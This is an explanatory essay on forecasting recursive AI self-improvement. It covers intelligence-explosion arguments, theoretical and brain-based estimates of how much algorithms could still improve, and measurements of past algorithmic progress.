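# Forecasting AI Self-Improvement When the Space of Possible Algorithms Is Poorly Known

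## What a forecast of AI self-improvement has to predict

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to making more capable AI systems, which contribute more in turn. The term covers everything from people doing nearly all the research with AI tools that save them some time to AI systems doing all of it. Forecasters care about the process because it could change how fast AI capabilities grow, and they disagree about whether it will. Much of the disagreement is about two quantities that nobody knows well: how much better the procedures inside AI systems could become, and how much work it takes to find the better ones.

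### The argument for an explosion, and its gap

The statistician I. J. Good proposed teaching a machine about its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that science would then develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the argument the form that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

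The last step needs repetition, which Good left implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the process, explicitly describes a first machine that designs a second, which designs a third, each better at AI research than the one before.

Even with the repetition added, the conclusion does not follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument premise by premise and found that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5 per cent in the one after. Every machine in that series improves on its designer, as Good said it could, but if the gains go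 on halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it does not. But even without a ceiling, improvements can become harder to find. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued this using computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, while chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose almost linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess in this respect, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad cites similar findings by Thompson and colleagues for Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

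The chess curve is weaker evidence than it looks because its shape depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, and a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers pointed out the general problem that, for almost any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails. One way to avoid this problem is to measure something that directly affects further research, such as the amount of computing needed for a given result.

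### How AI systems get better

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the model on data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to those numbers to improve its answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. The algorithms are the procedures involved: the layout of the model, the rule for adjusting the numbers, and the method of filtering the data.

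Researchers find better algorithms largely by training models with new ideas and looking at the results. These experiments use a great deal of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10. Running AI systems that help with research takes computing too.

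Three measures make it possible to reason about all this in numbers.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a level that took 1,000 units of compute last year takes 250 this year, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues use as their fixed level the accuracy with which GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, predicted text. The compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They describe this as a simple measure, and a fuller one would also count what models can do beyond predicting text.

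*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers, with the same computers, produce 0.4 per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.4. Elasticities are useful here because they can be multiplied across successive steps. Suppose 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability adds 0.8 per cent to the flow of new algorithmic improvements. One pass through this feedback loop then turns a 1 per cent gain in efficiency into a 0.4 per cent increase in that flow (0.5 × 0.8).

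### Five things that share a name

Two economists who worked on that paper are at METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. In a note there, they complain that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. The confusion matters in practice because someone who hears that AI writes much of a laboratory's code learns something about the present but very little about whether progress will keep accelerating.

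The mildest form of AI self-improvement is AI helping with research, which has happened for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists two examples: in 2016 AI was used to find better optimisation methods for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. Most technologies contribute to their own improvement in a similar way, as computers do when engineers use them to design new computers.

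Full automation of research is a much stronger condition, and it has two versions. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as *automatable* once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. It is *automated* only when AI actually does the work. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed long after they are no longer needed.

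Either kind of help may produce a one-time speed-up, in which progress is faster for a while and then levels off or slips back. For example, if training a model involves two procedures that each take half the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them, then reducing that procedure's compute to almost nothing would at most halve the total. A low limit on how much something can be improved has the same effect. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already work at 50 per cent efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can improve them by more than a factor of two.

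Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Those inputs have been growing, and training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, on an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Rapid progress under those conditions may come entirely from the added compute rather than from the feedback of AI improving AI. Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the artificial workforce improves. Acceleration could also, in principle, begin while people still do part of the work, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model it depends on the strength of the feedback.

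An intelligence explosion compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration might be too gentle to do that, or might stop too soon. Some writers use the phrase for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which is more clearly called *singular growth*. An old argument about computer speed, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, shows how such growth is mathematically possible. Suppose AIs design computers and double computer speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, but the AIs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules this out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An explosion in the ordinary sense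 only requires growth to become fast enough before something stops it.

### Three layers of ignorance

A forecast of these outcomes can be wrong because one number in a known equation is unknown. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the figure for recent progress is roughly 9 per cent, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they acknowledge that they have almost no direct evidence for this parameter. Laboratories could supply some, which would make the comparison between 9 and 15 per cent more informative.

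Such measurements help little if the equation is wrong. Uncertainty about the equations themselves is called *model uncertainty*. Economists usually assume, for convenience, that the pace of improvement depends on the current level of technology raised to some fixed power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that under this assumption all growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, while under other equations growth can outpace every exponential without ever doing so. It is just as unclear how human researchers, AI systems and experiments combine to produce discoveries.

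A forecast also has to account for algorithms that nobody has found. *Algorithm space*, the set of all procedures that could perform cognitive work, is mostly unexplored. An equation fitted to past data summarises the small part that people have searched, with the tools and motives they had. Algorithmic progress so far has mostly benefited very large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers were building ever larger runs and looked for algorithms to suit them. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to search elsewhere. They might or might not find, for example, a method that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use, and we could not settle this with a longer record of past progress. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design later machines, and he declined to predict the designs: "who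 am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. AI research contains plenty of risk in this sense. A laboratory that trains the same small model a thousand times from different random starting values, and sees thirty runs fail, can put the chance of failure at about 3 per cent. The chance that somebody will find, within ten years, an algorithm that cuts the cost of training a thousandfold is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because no such series of trials exists for it. A forecaster can still give it a probability, but that probability is based on judgement rather than an observed frequency.

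*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND on planning for the distant future, defines a broader idea, *deep uncertainty*, as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and AI self-improvement involves all three. Researchers disagree about the model, including whether smarter AI systems could make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Those who accept the same model give its inputs different probabilities. People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to welcome an early acceleration, because it could advance science but leave less time to build safeguards.

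Lempert and colleagues' definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, which matters for anyone who has to act on a forecast. If ten experts each give a government a confident probability but their numbers conflict, the government may be no better off. Lempert and colleagues also warn in the same study that factors quite unlike today's may dominate the long-term future, and undiscovered algorithms are one case of this problem.

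### Whether, how fast, how far and when

Whether progress accelerates depends on how strong the feedback is when outside inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the feedback is too weak at present but seems to be getting stronger. The METR note reviews factors that might cut an acceleration short, such as shortages of data or computing, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

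A forecast also has to predict speed, which depends on the *generation time*, the time from one improvement in AI to the next improvement it helps produce. Suppose each improvement makes the systems 10 per cent better. In a year, they would improve by 21 per cent with a generation time of six months, and about 140-fold with a generation time of one week. The growth rate is constant in both cases, but the second would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

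How far AI self-improvement goes depends on how much room for improvement remains in the space of possible algorithms, and on which capabilities are improving. Chalmers separates the capacity that amplifies itself, which might be just programming skill, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science. The second kind grows only to the extent that it is linked to the first. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mainly in work such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

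Forecasts of when self-improvement will happen have a poor record. Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 essay, and by 1965, according to Chalmers, he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. These misses are evidence against his dates but not against the argument about feedback, because a strong feedback loop can start late. The date also depends on more than technology. Chalmers qualified each step of his version of the argument with "absent defeaters", to allow for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Some prevention is already visible. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of computing could delay an acceleration that the algorithms would otherwise allow.

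## How much room there is for better algorithms

How far AI self-improvement can go depends on the gap between the best algorithms people have and the best that exist. Measuring such a gap requires both the best result found so far and a proven limit on how good any result can be. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, and nobody knew whether a shorter one existed. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how other researchers had proved by June that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left at most 69 units to gain. In May 2004 they raised that limit to 855,597, proving that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's. The work took the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

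People know roughly what current AI algorithms achieve with a given amount of compute, but nobody has proved how little compute would be enough to achieve the same results. Forecasters have looked for a substitute for that minimum in the theory of computation and in the human brain.

### Theorems about all possible algorithms

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that, in a limited sense, is as fast as any algorithm anyone will ever find. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster, you can run both side by side and stop when one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's method does the same with all possible programs, giving each a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of program length. It checks every answer the programs produce,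 so it only suits problems whose answers are quick to check.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives an upper bound on the time Levin's search takes. If a program *l* bits long would find and check the answer in time *t*, the search needs at most 2^*l* × *t*. Theorists call the method optimal because the factor 2^*l* doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But for a program of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word stored as text, the factor is around 10^30.

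Hutter's algorithm removes that factor. It spends 10 per cent of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, 10 per cent calculating those stated times, and 80 per cent running the fastest program it has proved correct so far. On large problems it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved. However, it also needs a one-off amount of computing time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the bounds on this "tremendous". *The New AI*, a survey that covers both methods, concludes that either kind of overhead may make them unusable. Hutter adds that his method does not help with poorly specified problems, and "make a more capable AI" is one.

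This implies that finding better algorithms requires no uniquely human ability, because a mechanical search would eventually find them. But the search may take longer than the age of the universe, and neither method shows in advance how good the best algorithm is.

A task may have no best algorithm for progress to converge on. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program can be replaced by another program that is faster on all but finitely many inputs, by as large a margin as you choose. The theorem gives no reason to expect endless progress in AI, because Blum constructed these problems for the proof and nobody has shown that training an AI system is one of them. Hutter also points out that the sequence of ever faster programs is incomputable, meaning that no procedure can list them one after another.

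Theorists can sometimes prove that every algorithm for a task needs at least a certain number of steps. This is called a complexity lower bound, and it resembles the lower bound on the length of the tour through Sweden. Some tasks must have such bounds, because a basic theorem of complexity theory guarantees that there are problems a computer can solve in a given time but not in much less. For most practical tasks, however, nobody has proved a strong lower bound, so computer scientists rely on conjectures.

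On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved one such conjecture, the *exponential time hypothesis*. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfies a set of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes 2^*n* attempts. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time for the hardest cases must still grow exponentially with *n*. Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

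OpenAI supplied a version of its proof in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the checked version proves a slightly lower speed than the paper claims, but one still high enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov's estimate that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

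If the proofs hold, the limit that experts assumed doesn't exist, but that wouldn't necessarily make anything faster in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only above 10^10000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The figure comes from a minor news site and needs confirming, but such thresholds are common in this field.

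Experts' intuitions about memory had already proved wrong in a similar way. For almost fifty years, specialists believed that a computation of *t* steps could need nearly *t* units of memory. Williams proved in 2025 that roughly the square root of *t* is enough, as Spektrum's *Informatik* describes.

AI models may also be starting to prove limits on how few steps an algorithm can take. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have settled how fast anyone can multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI training. The textbook method needs about 2*n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* matrices. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI presented a method whose steps grow as *n* to the power 2.25 and a proof that no lower exponent is possible, with the main claims formalised in Lean. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the lower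 exponent would cut the number of steps by a factor of about 1,000 if the overheads were equal, but they rarely are. Hutter noted in 2002 that a known algorithm with exponent 2.81 had so much overhead that the textbook method was faster at every practical size.

Even a proven lower bound on the computing needed for matrix multiplication would not set one for AI training, since a better learning algorithm might need far fewer multiplications. Most lower bounds also concern the worst case. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of progress beyond human-level AI, note that approximate methods often do well in practice with far less computing than the worst case requires. Complexity theory can therefore support a prediction that an AI system won't solve every instance of certain problems efficiently, but not that AI research will run out of improvements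 at some particular level.

### A ceiling that nobody can compute

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical definition of the most intelligent possible agent. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis about its surroundings and starts by giving simpler worlds exponentially more weight. It updates those weights as it observes, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward across the worlds that remain plausible. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent can expect more reward across all computable worlds with those starting weights, although a specialist can beat AIXI at a particular task.

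AIXI is also uncomputable, so no machine can run it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more compute, but for the straightforward versions, the compute needed for each equal step in intelligence grows rapidly.

This ceiling is useful for reasoning about how much data a learner needs. Even a perfect learner has to see some evidence before it can tell one possible world from another, and the theory behind AIXI describes how little evidence can be enough on average. The theory is almost no help with compute, because AIXI has no finite compute budget, so we can't measure how far an algorithm is from it. Nothing in the theory singles out the human level as a stopping point either, and Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off there, especially if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They also list physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum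 energy needed to erase a bit of information, but concede that such limits rarely settle whether a specific capability is possible.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is better evidence in one respect, because it is a working machine with limited resources. It runs on about 20 watts and learns to do scientific research within about thirty years. The space of possible algorithms includes whatever procedure the brain uses.

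Turning that into a number requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated this in several ways. One was to count the signals passing between neurons and estimate the arithmetic needed to imitate each. Another was to take a part of the brain whose job engineers understand, such as the retina, and scale up from the computing an artificial system needs for the same job. Carlsmith's main range was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. These figures assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

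The brain's low power use is weaker evidence about algorithms than people often suppose. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second and draws around 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one chip matches the brain's raw computing but uses about 35 times as much power, because neurons are more efficient hardware.

Over thirty years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, which is about 20 times as much. GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than any person but could not have done an AI researcher's job. If these figures are right, a much more efficient algorithm for learning to do research must exist. However, Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain weakens this argument,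 because it puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from a fifth of the brain's total to 2,000 times that total.

The gap in data is easier to see. A person hears perhaps a few hundred million words while growing up, whereas Genewein and colleagues mention public text collections of three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about 10,000 times as many. But a count of words leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and experiment. Evolution has already shaped the wiring and learning rules of a newborn's brain, so the computation a brain does in one lifetime may understate what it took to produce an adult.

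### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned these comparisons into a forecasting method. Her 2020 draft report on *biological anchors* estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, one with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, with 2020 algorithms. She took several quantities from biology as possible answers. The lowest was the computation a brain does on the way to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was all the computation our ancestors' nervous systems did since neurons first evolved, about 10^41 FLOP. The estimates in between combined the size of the brain or the genome with how artificial networks' need for data grows.

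Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate it would take about 17 years to cover the gap. Cotra spread her probability across the anchors, projected how fast training budgets would rise and algorithms would improve, and got a median date of around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation biology used does not reliably indicate how much an engineer will need, because biology and engineers use different methods. Cotra used several anchors partly to address this kind of doubt, but a weighted average of anchors still depends on the assumption that the true requirement lies among them.

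AI developers later passed 10^24 FLOP without producing transformative AI, so a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough with the algorithms they had. Algorithms also improved faster than Cotra had assumed. She expected the compute requirement to halve every two to three years, while Genewein and colleagues cite improvements of about threefold a year or more. In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. Forecasters now rely more on direct measurements of what AI systems can do, but estimates of how much algorithms can still improve continue to use the lifetime figure.

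### From the brain to 16 orders of magnitude

The most detailed such estimate is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They estimate that, from the point when an AI system can first do all AI research, training could become another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches what they call effective limits. The estimate has two parts.

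The lower part runs from that system to a human learner. They assume that training the system takes 10^28 FLOP, 10,000 times the 10^24 they give for a human lifetime, and that the trained system gets as much research out of each operation as a human expert does. On these assumptions, human learning is four orders of magnitude more efficient, which they widen to a range of two to six. Carlsmith's range alone would account for that whole spread, leaving no allowance for uncertainty about the 10^28.

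The upper part runs from human learning to the effective limits, and here Davidson and Houlden multiply seven factors.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Size of gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Far more training data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | A rule for training language models, applied to the brain |
| All learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times | People study for at most about eight hours a day |
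| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times | Judgement |
| Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times | Judgement |
| Going further in the direction of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times | A rough calculation from IQ |
| A better basic learning rule | 3 to 30 times | Judgement |
| Faster communication between copies | 3 to 10 times | Judgement |

The first row matters most. Chinchilla scaling is a rule, derived from language models, that training should use about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in a model. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as its adjustable numbers and assume it receives one piece of data per second, or 10^9 in thirty years. By that rule, the brain gets about two million times too little data, and a smaller network trained for longer could match it with four or five orders of magnitude less compute.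 But nobody knows whether the rule holds for brains, and one piece of data per second is a convention rather than a measurement. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may scale quite differently.

Together the seven factors give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden found the top of that range extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. They did not calculate the size of this adjustment, which is larger than the entire reduction since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2, a factor of 700 or just under three orders of magnitude. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the lower part gives a total of 6 to 16.

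Adding the ends of the ranges also means that the total reaches 14 only if every factor is at its maximum. If the seven factors were independent, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would have a 90% chance of lying between about 6.5 and 11.5. Independence is doubtful too, since someone who has overestimated one factor may well have overestimated the others. The authors call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

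Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude measure gains in capability from a fixed amount of training compute. A gain of ten orders would make a training run of 10^28 FLOP as productive as one of 10^38 FLOP with the original algorithms. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of capability, which is the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency. If a human-level researcher took 10^28 FLOP to train, a reduction of ten orders would bring that down to 10^18 FLOP, which a brain performs in 17 minutes at Carlsmith's central estimate. A forecaster who reads the 6 to 16 orders as savings in compute could therefore badly underestimate how much compute human-level AI will need.

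### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects more abrupt progress than the gradual climb described by Davidson and Houlden's range. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the brain's cortex runs a fairly simple, general-purpose learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found, and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not a version of it. He expects that once someone finds this algorithm, training it will take a tiny amount of compute by current standards. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research.

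He begins his case by noting that humans went from stone tools to particle physics with little change in their brains and no earlier civilisation to copy. The genome that specifies the brain is also small. Davidson and Houlden put its information at no more than about 10^9 bits, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well. Given this and Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, it seems that a short program on a modest computer can learn to do almost anything people do.

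A short program can still be very hard to find. Levin's search would need up to 2^*l* times the program's running time to find a program of *l* bits, so a blind search for anything near the length of the genome is infeasible. Evolution needed far less computation than that, but on Cotra's figures it may still have used 10^41 FLOP. Unlike evolution, researchers can study working brains and reason about why they work. But they have done so for decades without finding the algorithm, which is at least weak evidence that it isn't easy to recognise.

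Hardware may also matter. Davidson and Houlden note that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together. An algorithm suited to 10^14 slow synapses that each store their own memory might run badly on chips that spend much of their time moving data. But chips also allow procedures that the brain cannot use, such as applying the same learned numbers in many parts of a network.

Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which counts against a sudden jump. But those gains came from people improving a family of methods they already had, and Byrnes is predicting a different family. Genewein and colleagues also consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, and warn that this is no reason to dismiss them. Byrnes's argument makes it plausible that a powerful algorithm could need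 little compute, which gives a forecast a long tail of fast outcomes. It doesn't support the figure of thirty person-years, because nothing about the brain indicates how long people would need to imitate it.

### Limits outside the algorithm

Some critics think the limit lies outside the algorithms. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He pointed out that a human brain without human society doesn't develop human abilities, and that people with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little.

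Chollet supported the claim about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied the same year that the real world, unlike that average, has regularities, and that a method that exploits them can do better at nearly everything people care about. AIXI illustrates the reply, because it has the best average performance of any agent once simpler worlds get more weight.

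The argument about culture is harder to dismiss. If knowledge builds up mainly in a society, a forecaster should consider a population of AIs doing research, together with their shared records, rather than a single model. Such a population would start with everything humans have written, and its members could copy what one of them had learned directly into the others, which people can't do. But it would still have to get new facts about the world from experiments, and only as fast as those experiments could be run.

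In his 2017 paper *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall used a formal model of an agent that tries to predict its environment. He argued that there are strict limits to how much the agent can improve its predictions by rewriting itself, because once it draws the best possible conclusions from the data it has, only more data will help. He concluded that people worried about superintelligence should pay attention to who can collect and store data.

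Benthall is right that such a limit exists, and the theory behind AIXI has a similar one. Whether it will matter soon depends on how close AI systems are to it. Language models learn from 10,000 times as many words as a child does, which suggests that they are still far from the limit, at least for language. In some fields, a system can also generate its own data. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. For tasks where a system can't do this, such as predicting an economy years ahead, the limit could apply much earlier, however good the algorithm. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones are expensive.

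### Knowing that an algorithm exists and knowing what it costs to find

All these arguments are about which algorithms exist. How hard those algorithms are to find is a separate question, and the two can be completely unrelated. If the new 3-SAT algorithms are correct, they were just as correct in 1999, when experts conjectured that nothing of the kind was possible, and only the searcher had changed by 2026. The search then seems to have become easier still, because Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation only a month after the companies' announcements. Knowing that something is possible can make the next search easier, and the brain helps AI researchers in the same way.

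Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much algorithms could still improve would need to know how the research required for each improvement compares with the last. Suppose ten orders of magnitude of improvement remain, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. If each takes the same amount of research as the one before, a growing population of AI researchers could achieve them at an increasing pace. If each takes ten times as much as the one before, the last will take a billion times as much as the first, and progress may stall with most of the possible improvement unrealized. If only three orders of magnitude remained but took little research, AI systems might achieve them all in a few months.

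## What past algorithmic progress cost

Researchers have often measured how fast algorithms improved, but seldom how much work the improvements took. A yearly rate alone is a poor guide to how much work an improvement takes, because the rate also depends on how many people were searching and how much computing they had. Still, most of the available measurements are yearly rates, and forecasts of AI self-improvement usually start from them.

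### Algorithms across computing

In 2013 Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in six domains, including chess, Go, physics simulation and SAT solving. For chess and Go, she used published results to estimate how much playing strength a doubling of hardware adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that she found algorithmic gains of roughly 50 to 100 per cent of hardware gains. Grace advised treating her figures as optimistic, partly because people tend to notice problems on which progress is fast.

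*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better chips.

Case studies like these favour problems on which somebody was making progress. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, instead took their problems from 57 textbooks and traced 113 "families" of algorithms through more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. About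 half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, because somebody found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps.

The median algorithm family improved by 6 per cent a year for inputs of a thousand items and by 28 per cent for inputs of a billion, because a method that scales better saves more on larger inputs. Improvements also arrive more unevenly than these averages suggest. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a way to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, without the exponential number of steps that the obvious method takes. Hu and Tucker improved on his method the same year, and fifty years later nobody had found an exact method that scales better.

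In the 1970s, computer scientists improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson could not establish why. Some algorithms may already have been the best possible, the remaining improvements may have been harder to find, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. All three explanations fit the slowdown, but they imply different forecasts.

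### Estimating progress from old AI models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency in AI by how much compute models need to reach a chosen target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 image classifiers and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The article objects that such results depend heavily on the target. An early model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms appear to matter little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms appear to account for nearly all of the progress.

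Ho and colleagues avoided relying on a single target by fitting an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified notation, it is

L = (A / N^a) × e^(−gt) + (B / D^b) × e^(−ht)

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the model's size in parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the publication date in years. The other letters are constants that the fit estimates. Bigger models and more text reduce the error, and the two exponential terms let it fall over time even when N and D stay the same. If doubling a model's size cuts the first term by 5 per cent and a year of progress cuts it by 10 per cent, a year is worth about two doublings in size. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, multiplying the yearly gains for size and for data gives the yearly gain for compute.

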